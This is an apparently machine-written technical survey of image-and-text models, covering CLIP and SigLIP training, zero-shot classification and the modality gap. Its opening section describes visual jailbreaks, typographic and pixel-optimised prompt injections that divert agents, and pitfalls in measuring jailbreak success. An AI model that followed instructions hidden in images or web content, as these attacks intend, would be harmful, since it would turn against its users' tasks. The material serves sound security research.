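# Image-and-text models from CLIP to GPT-4V and their successors: shared representations and safety failures

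## Embeddings, language models and the kinds of attack

Image-and-text models are AI systems that process pictures and written language together. An early and influential one is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, which scores how well an image and a sentence match. Vision-language models (VLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4V of 2023, take images and text as input and reply in text, so a user can ask questions about a photograph. Developers also build VLMs into agents, programs that use screenshots to decide where to click and what to type. These systems make ordinary mistakes, such as miscounting objects, and attackers can also target them through images, which is not possible with a text-only system.

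### Networks, embeddings and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters the network as numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on to the output. Developers start with random weights, run examples through the network, measure the error and adjust the weights to reduce it.

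The adjustment depends on the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. If the gradient is +2 for one weight and −3 for another, lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 cuts the error by about 0.05. Training repeats such steps an enormous number of times.

The gradients used to train a model's weights can also be used to attack it. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute how to change each pixel to push the output towards a chosen result. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, explain that images suit this method well because pixel values vary continuously, so gradients apply directly. Text is harder to attack this way because it comes in discrete units, and no word lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to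 "dog". Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the automated text attacks of the time mostly failed against a chatbot with safety training, while altered images worked easily on comparable models that accepted pictures. Researchers have since found better ways to search over text, so the gap has narrowed.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent an image or a text. The network is called an encoder, and an image encoder turns pixels into one or more embeddings. Google's *Embeddings*, a page from the company's machine-learning course, illustrates the idea with dishes rated on how much they resemble a sandwich and how much a dessert. Apple strudel might be at (0.5, 0.3) and a hot dog at (0.2, −0.5). Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, and most of the dimensions have no meaning that a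 person could name.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add), and |a| is the length of the vector. For the strudel and the hot dog, the dot product is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The lengths are √0.34 ≈ 0.583 and √0.29 ≈ 0.539, which multiply to about 0.314. The similarity is −0.05 / 0.314 ≈ −0.16. The scale runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions), so this score indicates that the two foods are roughly unrelated.

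Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors grows with their length. Google warns that items that appear often in training data tend to have long vectors, which can skew the dot product. Scaling every vector to length 1 makes the two scores equal.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), compares images with text. One encoder produces an embedding of the image, another produces an embedding of each candidate text, and cosine similarity measures how closely they match. The comparison is meaningful only if both encoders place their embeddings in one shared space. Contrastive training creates that space by raising the scores of true image-caption pairs and lowering those of mismatched ones.

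### Next-token prediction and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "she put the kettle on the", "stove" might get 60% and "table" 10%. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces long answers, and the randomness means the same question can get different answers. In a VLM, vectors computed from the image go into the model's input along with the text.

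A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. Carlini and colleagues note that internet text contains few examples of instructions being followed, so the model often fails to follow them. It also reproduces the abuse and bias in its data. Developers therefore train it further. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of tasks carried out as asked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

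Safety training uses the same tools to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. In a supervised stage, a model answers sensitive prompts that include the relevant policy, and a second model filters out unsafe answers. Developers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompts. A reinforcement stage then rewards good replies. For years the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. The weakness of this approach showed in OpenAI's o3 model, which gave full technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request looked like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded more suspicious.

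For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores the safety of the reply itself, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful but plainly unsafe answer gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a polite refusal with useful alternatives might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a controlled comparison, the new reward made replies to ambiguous requests safer, while replies to openly malicious requests stayed about as safe as before.

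With either reward, training teaches the model to refuse by changing which tokens are likely, and the change is most reliable on inputs like those in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two ways to get around it. One makes safety conflict with another trained behaviour, such as following the user's instructions. The other uses an input that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover. Images are an obvious candidate for the second method, and Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent in an image.

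Much of this literature calls safety training "alignment", but the word has another meaning in work on images and text. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses "semantic alignment" for the closeness of matched image and text embeddings, while Carlini and colleagues use "align" for making a model conform to its developers' principles. A model can have either property without the other. For example, CLIP's image and text embeddings are aligned, but CLIP has no behavior to regulate. Both senses appear in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), which raises the similarity of image and text embeddings to probe "safety alignment". It is clearer to use "aligned" only for embeddings and "safety training" for the other sense.

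### What the image carries and what goes wrong

The names of the attacks are also inconsistent. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies often refer to visual prompt injections as typographic attacks. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) uses "typographic prompt injection" for a harmful request turned into a picture of text, which others would call a jailbreak. Two questions clear up most of the confusion. The first is whether the attack relies on readable words, a depicted meaning, or pixels optimised by computer. The second is whether the model misperceives the scene, complies with a harmful request, or drops its user's task for someone else's. Any answer to the first can go with any answer to the second, as these simplified examples show.

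| | Misperception | Compliance with a harmful request | Diversion from the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readable words** | A tennis ball with "lemon" written on it passes for a lemon | A model answers a handwritten request that it would refuse in typed form | Small print on a web page sends a shopping agent to another product |
| **Depicted meaning** | A tunnel painted on a wall passes for a real one | A scene implies the forbidden object that the typed question leaves out | A drawn arrow leads a delivery robot off its route |
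| **Optimised pixels** | Faint noise turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign | Faint noise in a photograph makes a chatbot produce abuse | Faint noise in a desktop wallpaper makes an agent open an attacker's page |

In its older, narrower sense, "typographic attack" refers to the top-left cell. "Adversarial perturbation" refers to the whole bottom row, since it describes only the carrier. "Visual jailbreak" and "visual prompt injection" refer to the middle and right-hand columns. One image can also combine carriers, as in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, which adds optimised pixel changes on top of readable words.

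The columns also tend to differ in who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues separate a malicious user, who wants forbidden output and has no need to hide the attempt, from a malicious third party, who plants material in data that an honest user's system will process. The third party's attack can work because a language model gets its instructions and its data through the same channel, a design flaw that Vassilev and colleagues compare to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Text on a web page enters the model much as the user's request does, and nothing built in stops the model from treating it as a command.

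A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they want, know and control. The attacker's knowledge matters most in attacks that optimise an image's pixels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer of a commercial service can. Some attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but doesn't have its weights. An attacker can also optimise an image on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed model. If the attack works on the closed model, it is said to transfer. Attacks that rely on readable words in an image, or on the meaning of what it depicts, need no gradients, so anyone who can make a picture can try them.

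### How researchers count success

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. An attempt usually means one harmful request together with all the tries allowed for it. The rate depends on at least three choices that vary between papers, and sometimes within one.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight text attacks on three language models with the same 50 requests and judged the replies in several ways. Translating requests into languages that are scarce in training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Much of the gap came from replies that neither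 refused nor gave harmful help. For example, 31 of one model's 50 replies only translated the request back into English. The classifier was not always more lenient than the language model, since an attack built on nested fiction succeeded 0% of the time according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model.

Even a shared judge can mislead if its errors fall unevenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If a attack truly succeeds with probability α, the expected measured rate is

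TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models on which an attack really works half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 the measured rate is 46%; with 0.90 and 0.30 it is 60%. One model looks safer, and the whole difference lies in the judge. Azulay and colleagues took more care than most, with a majority vote of three language models and disagreements settled towards refusal. Still, two of those three judges were also among the six models under attack, and other work has found that language models can favour their own output.

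An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, while 90 tries produce at least one success about 60% of the time. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a method with 392 tries per request scored 89%, while a rival with a single final try scored 31%. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Nguyen and colleagues turned one attack's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit by changing the number of tries allowed and how one of the attacks spread its search.

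Tests with images show the same effect. One attack in Azulay and colleagues' study encodes a request in pictorial symbols. It succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15.1% of requests in one try and 40.9% within five. If every request were equally hard and the tries independent, the formula would give about 56% for five tries. The lower observed rate suggests that the attack works easily for some requests and hardly ever for others, so success rates over a few tries don't reliably predict rates over many.

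The requests used to test attacks can also be a problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used kind of test, a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models "failed" 31% to 52% of the time with no attack applied. Some of the prompts asked for tips on adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten about political activities, they judged one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such questions has not necessarily failed, and an attack tested on them gets credit for answers the model would have given without it.

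## How CLIP learns to match images with captions

Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand from a fixed list of categories. The standard collection, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. A network trained on it can only assign those labels, and adding a category requires collecting and labelling more pictures. Many web pages already show a picture next to words about it, so gathering training data from them takes less work.

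CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, learns from pairs of images and captions. OpenAI adapted the method from medical research. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) introduced ConVIRT, a system that learned from medical images and the text doctors wrote about them in their ordinary work. ConVIRT was trained contrastively in both directions, from image to text and from text to image. It and similar projects at the time used 100,000 to 200,000 images. OpenAI simplified the method and trained CLIP on 400 million pairs.

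### Gathering 400 million pairs

The carefully captioned datasets of the time were small. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, two of the most popular, had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million, but many of their titles were just camera file names. When OpenAI kept only the images with real English titles or descriptions, 15 million remained.

OpenAI therefore built its own dataset, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes. The company drew up 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. It added word pairs that tend to occur together, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database. It then searched public web sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries, and included at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep common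 subjects from crowding out rare ones. The average is only 800 pairs per query, so most queries must have stayed far below the limit.

Google took the opposite approach in the same year with ALIGN, presented in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021). ALIGN has the same two-encoder design and learned from over a billion images with their alt text, the descriptions that web authors attach to pictures. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts the figure at 1.8 billion pairs and explains that ALIGN's developers filtered as little as possible and relied on quantity to make up for the noise.

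One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the source of the training data has little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on particular subjects. The company trained one model on the usable part of YFCC100M and another on an equally large sample of its own data. Without task-specific training, their average accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the YFCC100M model scored 48.6% on flower species, compared with 21.7% for the other, and 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%. OpenAI guesses that the YFCC100M model did better on flowers because photographers like to take pictures of them. A model trained this way is good at recognizing the subjects people post, and it can also learn from pairs that an attacker has planted.

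### From a batch of pairs to a loss

Training works on batches. For a batch of N pairs, one step goes like this:

1. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each caption.
2. Two learned matrices, one for images and one for captions, project these vectors into a space with a common number of dimensions. Without this step the two kinds of vector might not even have the same number of entries.
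3. The software scales every vector to length 1, so that dot products are cosine similarities.
4. It compares every image with every caption, which fills a table of N rows and N columns. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N cells are mismatches.
5. It turns each row and each column of the table into probabilities and measures how much probability the true pair gets.
6. It uses the gradients of the resulting error to adjust both encoders, both matrices and a scale factor called the temperature.

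OpenAI tried two designs for the image encoder. A ResNet slides small filters across the picture, while a Vision Transformer cuts the picture into square patches and exchanges information between them over many layers. The Vision Transformers used computing power about three times as efficiently as the ResNets. The best CLIP model divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that the matching score uses only the final output of one extra slot, the class token, and not the final outputs for the patches. The class token therefore has to gather all the information the score depends on from the whole picture. The text encoder is also a transformer. It takes at most 76 tokens, and its output at the end of the text represents the whole caption.

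Write xᵢ for the normalised embedding of image i, yᵢ for the embedding of its caption, and τ for the temperature. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction uses the scores in row i of the table. It is a softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and it gives the probability that image i belongs with caption i out of all the captions in the batch. The second fraction uses the scores in column i and gives the probability that caption i belongs with image i out of all the images. The negative logarithm of either probability is the cross-entropy. It is 0 when the true pair gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

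Suppose a batch has three pairs and the encoders produce these similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo of the dog** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Photo of the bus** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Photo of the soup** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

OpenAI started training at a temperature of 0.07. Dividing by 0.07 turns 0.30 into 4.29 and 0.20 into 2.86, whose exponentials are about 72.7 and 17.4. The true caption for the dog gets a probability of 72.7 / (72.7 + 17.4 + 17.4) ≈ 0.68. Every row and column gives the same result here, so the loss is −log 0.68 ≈ 0.39.

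Training adjusts the temperature along with the weights. OpenAI capped the scale factor 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable above that. At a scale of 100, the same similarities become 30 and 20. The true caption then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 2e⁻¹⁰), which is over 0.999, so the loss is close to zero even though the embeddings have not changed.

A small difference in cosine can therefore change the probabilities a lot. The true pairs in the example have a cosine of only 0.30, which looks poor on a scale that runs to 1, but the softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding 0.5 to every cell would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A probability of 99.9% means that one text scored higher than the others, but it doesn't guarantee that the text describes the picture well. An attacker also needs to change the scores only slightly to change the result. If two labels score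 0.25 and 0.23 at a scale of 100, the first gets 88% and the second 12%, and lowering the first score by 0.02 while raising the second by 0.02 swaps these probabilities.

### Why OpenAI dropped caption prediction

OpenAI first trained an image network and a text transformer together to predict each image's caption word by word, but this was slow. The transformer had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computing power as the image encoder. This method needed three times as many training images to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet's categories as a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Keeping the simpler treatment of text but training the model to match images with captions instead of predicting words made learning another four times as efficient, or about twelve times as efficient as the original method.

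The likely reason is that people write many different things next to a picture. A photograph of a dog might come with the dog's name, a joke or the date of a holiday, and nobody could guess the exact words from the pixels. Picking the right caption out of a batch is easier because it only requires a general fit. The comparison somewhat favours matching, because the models were tested on choosing among category names, which closely resembles the matching task. OpenAI acknowledged the drawback that CLIP can only rank texts that someone gives it, while a captioning model can produce a new description.

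Matching is harder in larger batches. If a batch has only three captions, one each about an animal, a vehicle and food, a model that can tell those categories apart gets everything right. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image has 32,767 wrong captions, and for a photo of a dog on a beach, some of those will also describe dogs on beaches. If the true pair scores 0.30 and all the wrong ones score 0.20, at a scale of 100, the true caption gets only about 40% of the probability. Reaching 99% would take a gap of 0.15 rather than 0.10. To keep reducing the loss, the model has to learn finer distinctions.

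Even batches this large rarely contain two captions that use the same words in a different order, so the loss does little to make CLIP take word order into account. The method also treats every caption but one as wrong for each image, which is a mistake whenever two pairs in a batch show much the same thing.

Training CLIP took a lot of computing. OpenAI went through its dataset 32 times, processing 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, in about 390,000 batches. At one image per second, that would take 405 years. The largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

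### How label texts become a classifier

In zero-shot classification, CLIP sorts images into categories that a user supplies, without having learned a list of categories in training. To sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses, the user writes a text for each label, such as "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP scores each photograph against each text. The software then applies the same softmax as in training and picks the label with the highest probability.

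The result is mathematically an ordinary linear classifier, like the one that usually forms the last layer of an image network. It has one list of weights per category and multiplies each list with the features of the image. Those weights are normally learned from labelled examples, but here the text encoder computes them from the label texts, and the software can store them and reuse them for every image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes all of CLIP's training in these terms, as practice on a series of made-up classification tasks, each with 32,768 categories and one example per category.

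The wording of the labels affects CLIP's accuracy. A single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet has both construction cranes and the birds, and in a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog. Captions on the web are also rarely single words. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small ...", added another 3.5 points without extra computation per image, because each label still has a single embedding.

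### Results on ImageNet and on changed styles

With this method, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The previous zero-shot result, from a much smaller 2017 system, was 11.5%. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images. A classifier trained on CLIP's image features would need about 16 labelled examples per category to do as well on ImageNet as CLIP did using only the label texts. The best models trained on ImageNet itself reached 88.4%.

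The term "zero-shot" needs a small qualification because OpenAI's researchers checked their progress against the full validation sets many times while developing CLIP, which someone with a truly new task could not do. They also searched for test images that appeared in the training data and found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets. This overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

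In OpenAI's tests, CLIP recognized objects in artwork and sketches more accurately than Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest ImageNet models of the time. CLIP scored 88.9% to EfficientNet's 74.7% on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 60.2% to 47.6% on sketches. EfficientNet led by 88.3% to 76.2% on ImageNet itself, and by 84.9% to 77.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong.

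CLIP's robustness seems to come partly from not having been fitted to the quirks of ImageNet. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to ImageNet's training images on top of CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but accuracy fell by 4.7 points on renditions and 2.8 points on sketches. The other reason is probably CLIP's training data, which came from the web and so included many drawings and paintings, such as cartoons of dogs, that are missing from a training set of photographs. Handwritten digits help test this explanation, because OpenAI found almost no similar images in CLIP's data. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, and a very simple classifier working on the raw pixels did better. CLIP's robustness thus seems to result from broad coverage, which gives no reason to expect good results on images unlike any in the training set.

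### Where zero-shot classification is weak

CLIP performed poorly on some tasks. The table shows results for a CLIP model with a large Vision Transformer and for a linear classifier that OpenAI trained on labelled examples, using features from the same image encoder.

| Task | Guessing evenly | CLIP with label texts | Trained classifier on CLIP's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest car (4 classes) | 25% | 23.1% | 64.7% |
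| Number of objects in a computer-drawn scene (8 classes) | 12.5% | 24.3% | 57.8% |
| Tumour in a tissue sample (2 classes) | 50% | 58.8% | 85.8% |
| Land use in satellite images (10 classes) | 10% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 2.3% | 50.3% | 92.5% |
| Aircraft variants (100 classes) | 1% | 36.1% | 69.4% |

The last two columns suggest that the image encoder often captures the relevant information but that comparing images with text doesn't recover it. This fits the training data, since hardly anyone who posts a street scene mentions how far away the nearest car is. The trained classifiers also used features from before the projection into the shared space, and the projection may discard some of the information they relied on. Some of the low scores are less serious failures than others, because most people couldn't find a tumour in a tissue sample without training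 either, whereas they can count objects and recognise traffic signs.

### SigLIP and the sigmoid loss

CLIP's softmax has a practical drawback. Computing any one probability takes the scores of a whole row or column, so the many processors that share a batch have to exchange all their embeddings and hold a very large table in memory. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed this dependence. Their model, SigLIP, treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question: do this image and this text belong together? The loss is

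L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, t is a learned scale like CLIP's 1/τ, and b is a learned bias. SigLIP includes the bias because mismatches far outnumber matches. A batch with 16,384 true pairs has about 268 million mismatched ones. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. Since similarities are close to 0 at that point, every pair gets a match probability of about 0.000045, roughly the true share of matches in a large batch. If b started at 0, every pair would get about 50%, and the first training steps would go toward correcting that.

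The three-pair example shows how the two losses differ. With a scale of 100 and a bias of −25, true pairs at 0.30 get σ(5), or 99.3%, and false pairs at 0.20 get σ(−5), or 0.7%. If every similarity rises by 0.10, CLIP's loss stays the same, because it depends only on the gaps between similarities. SigLIP's loss rises sharply, because the false pairs are now at 0.30 and count as matches. The sigmoid loss trains the model towards a fixed threshold, which is 0.25 in this example. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically apply a softmax over the candidate labels when they classify images. The bias then cancels out, so they lose the fixed threshold. Like CLIP, SigLIP has a modality gap, a separation between image and text embeddings within the shared space.

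The new sigmoid loss needed less memory than the softmax loss, so Zhai and colleagues could fit 4,096 pairs in a batch on four of Google's TPU chips instead of 2,048. They also tested larger batches, up to a million pairs in one set-up. Gains largely stopped at around 32,000, close to the size OpenAI had chosen, contrary to the common belief that bigger is always better. SigLIP did best at that size and the softmax version at 98,000, while batches of 307,000 made both worse. Another experiment showed that the model learns mostly from the most difficult mismatches. Quality barely dropped when the researchers kept only those in each batch, but training failed when they kept only the easiest.

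SigLIP's published scores are well above CLIP's. With image encoders of the same size and the same number of patches, it reaches 76.2% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 68.3%. The loss doesn't explain the whole gap, because SigLIP also trained on a different dataset, Google's WebLI, and processed about three times as many examples during training. When Zhai and colleagues trained models with each loss on WebLI, the sigmoid loss was clearly better with small batches and only slightly better when each loss had its best batch size.

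### SigLIP 2 and the return of captions

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the sigmoid loss and added other training tasks. A text decoder attached to the image encoder learns to write captions, to locate the part of an image that a phrase describes, and to describe a given part. The last fifth of training adds two tasks that need no text. In one, the encoder gets a small piece of an image and has to match the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the whole image. In the other, it has to fill in the features of hidden patches. Google used the decoder only during training and left it out of the released model.

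Caption prediction thus came back as a supplement to matching, a combination OpenAI had itself suggested. The benefit shows mainly in tasks that depend on where things are in an image. Between SigLIP and SigLIP 2, a large image encoder's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.5% on ImageNet, and from 67.3% to 86.0% on a test of finding the object that a phrase refers to. CLIP had scored 65.2% on the second test. The researchers trained the same kind of small decoder on top of each frozen encoder for that test, so the difference must come from the image features. The added tasks train the encoder to retain positions, which a score based on one embedding per image does little to encourage.

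### Open data and filtering

OpenAI published CLIP's weights and code but not its dataset, so other groups had to assemble their own. The results show how much performance depends on the data. All the models in this table have a large image encoder that works on 256 patches, and the scores are for zero-shot classification on ImageNet, as reported by Tschannen and colleagues.

| Model | Main difference from CLIP | ImageNet |
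|---|---|---|
| CLIP | | 75.5% |
| OpenCLIP | Public web data | 74.0% |
| MetaCLIP | Web data balanced across a list of concepts | 79.2% |
| SigLIP | Sigmoid loss, WebLI data | 80.5% |
| DFN | A trained network filters the data | 82.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Added training tasks, multilingual data | 82.5% |

MetaCLIP and DFN stay close to CLIP's method and mostly change which pairs go into training, yet they gain four to seven points. However, DFN's developers had fine-tuned the filtering network on ImageNet and two other standard benchmarks, so the filter favours pairs that resemble the test material. Other groups keep the images and have a VLM write better captions.

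SigLIP 2 is trained on data from WebLI, which has 10 billion images and texts in 109 languages. 90% of the training pairs come from English pages and 10% from pages in other languages. Google also filtered the data to weaken links between gender and occupation. OpenAI had found this kind of bias in CLIP too. The original SigLIP matched random objects with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for SigLIP 2. An even split would be 50%.

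### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

Contrastive training remains a standard way to produce image encoders, though there are now alternatives. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main ones: learning from images alone, reconstructing images, and copying the features of existing encoders. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) finds that nearly all contrastive models use a Vision Transformer. Contrastive training does not always require as much data as CLIP used. The developers of *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a large scientific VLM, trained its image encoder contrastively on about 300 million pairs from named datasets such as LAION-COCO.

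*Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent CLIP-type model from the French company Mistral. The model still uses CLIP's original softmax loss, with batches of about 150,000 pairs from a pool of 7.6 billion. It accepts images of any shape, texts of any length, and video. The first and longest stage of training took 6.1 days on 512 graphics processors.

The same researchers tested 14 other openly available encoders under equal conditions and reported each model's best result across several image sizes. Meta's PE-Core-G led on ImageNet with 85.2%, ahead of the largest SigLIP 2 model with 84.0% and Clipstral with 82.3%. The gains over CLIP are larger on some of CLIP's weak points, such as aircraft variants, of which PE-Core-G identifies 77.7%. But no model is best at everything. PE-Core-G put the right item first only 13.7% of the time when matching pictures with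 captions in 35 languages other than English, compared with 59.7% for Clipstral.

Small details remain a problem for all of them. Tomasini and colleagues took 191 large photographs and wrote two to four captions for each, identical except for one detail, such as whether the statues on a distant bridge are golden or white. The encoders chose the right caption 36.0% to 45.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% for random guessing and 98.6% for people. Some of the failures occurred because several encoders cut off long captions, sometimes before the words that differed. But Clipstral processes the full text and still scored only 40.3%. Cropping the picture to the relevant spot raised its score to 67.5%, so much of the difficulty lies in finding a small detail in a large scene, though it still chose the wrong caption about a third of the time.

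## What the shared space contains

CLIP's encoders put images and captions into one vector space, but in separate regions, so a photograph of a dog lies far from the words "a photo of a dog". In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 images and their captions with CLIP and found that the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Every vector in the space has length 1, so no two points can be more than 2 apart. They called this separation the modality gap (a "modality" is a kind of data) and also found it in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

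### How matching works across a gap

Suppose three images are at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) on a grid, with their captions directly below them at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The squared distance from the first image to its own caption is 1, and to the second caption it is 2. If the whole row of captions moves down until the gap between the rows is 10, the squared distances become 100 and 101. The right caption is still the nearest, and the difference is still 1. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so ranking captions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity.

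CLIP's softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a gap like this adds almost nothing to the training loss. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a similar drawing in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* Once every true pair is closer together than any mismatched pair, the loss and its gradient can both be near zero, even if the two rows don't coincide.

On a sphere the gap has a small price. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, model it as one extra coordinate, which is +γ for every image and −γ for every caption, while the other coordinates shrink to keep the length at 1. A cosine of s then becomes

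(1 − γ²) s − γ²

The subtracted γ² is the same for all pairs and cancels in the softmax. In this model, CLIP's gap of 0.82 means γ is at most 0.41. The differences between scores therefore shrink by up to 17%, which a slightly larger scale factor would offset. With γ at 0.41, even a perfect match could score only about 0.66, which is one reason a true pair's cosine can look low.

In the drawing, the images and captions are in different positions, but the step from each image to the next is the same as the step between their captions. Real embeddings match this picture only roughly. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) note in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that images and texts in CLIP have different neighbours within their own regions. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that closing the gap doesn't guarantee that each image matches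 its caption. In the drawing, for example, reversing the order of the captions and sliding them up onto the images would make the two centres coincide but put two of the three captions on the wrong image.

### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the state of the networks before training. An untrained network maps all its inputs to nearly the same direction, so the embeddings form a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. The researchers initialized one network 25 times with different random weights and got 25 different cones. CLIP has two encoders, so its images and captions start out in separate cones.

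To test how much the starting position matters, Liang and colleagues trained two small CLIP models. The first started normally, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. The initial separation between the cones therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can produce a gap without it.

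Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, went further and removed the captions. They gave two image encoders the same 2,048 images, moved their embeddings together at the start, and trained until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could then tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from. But the centres of the two sets of embeddings had moved only slightly apart, to a squared distance of 0.06, compared with 0.66 for a CLIP model they fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This shows that the loss can separate the embeddings, but not that it accounts for the whole distance.

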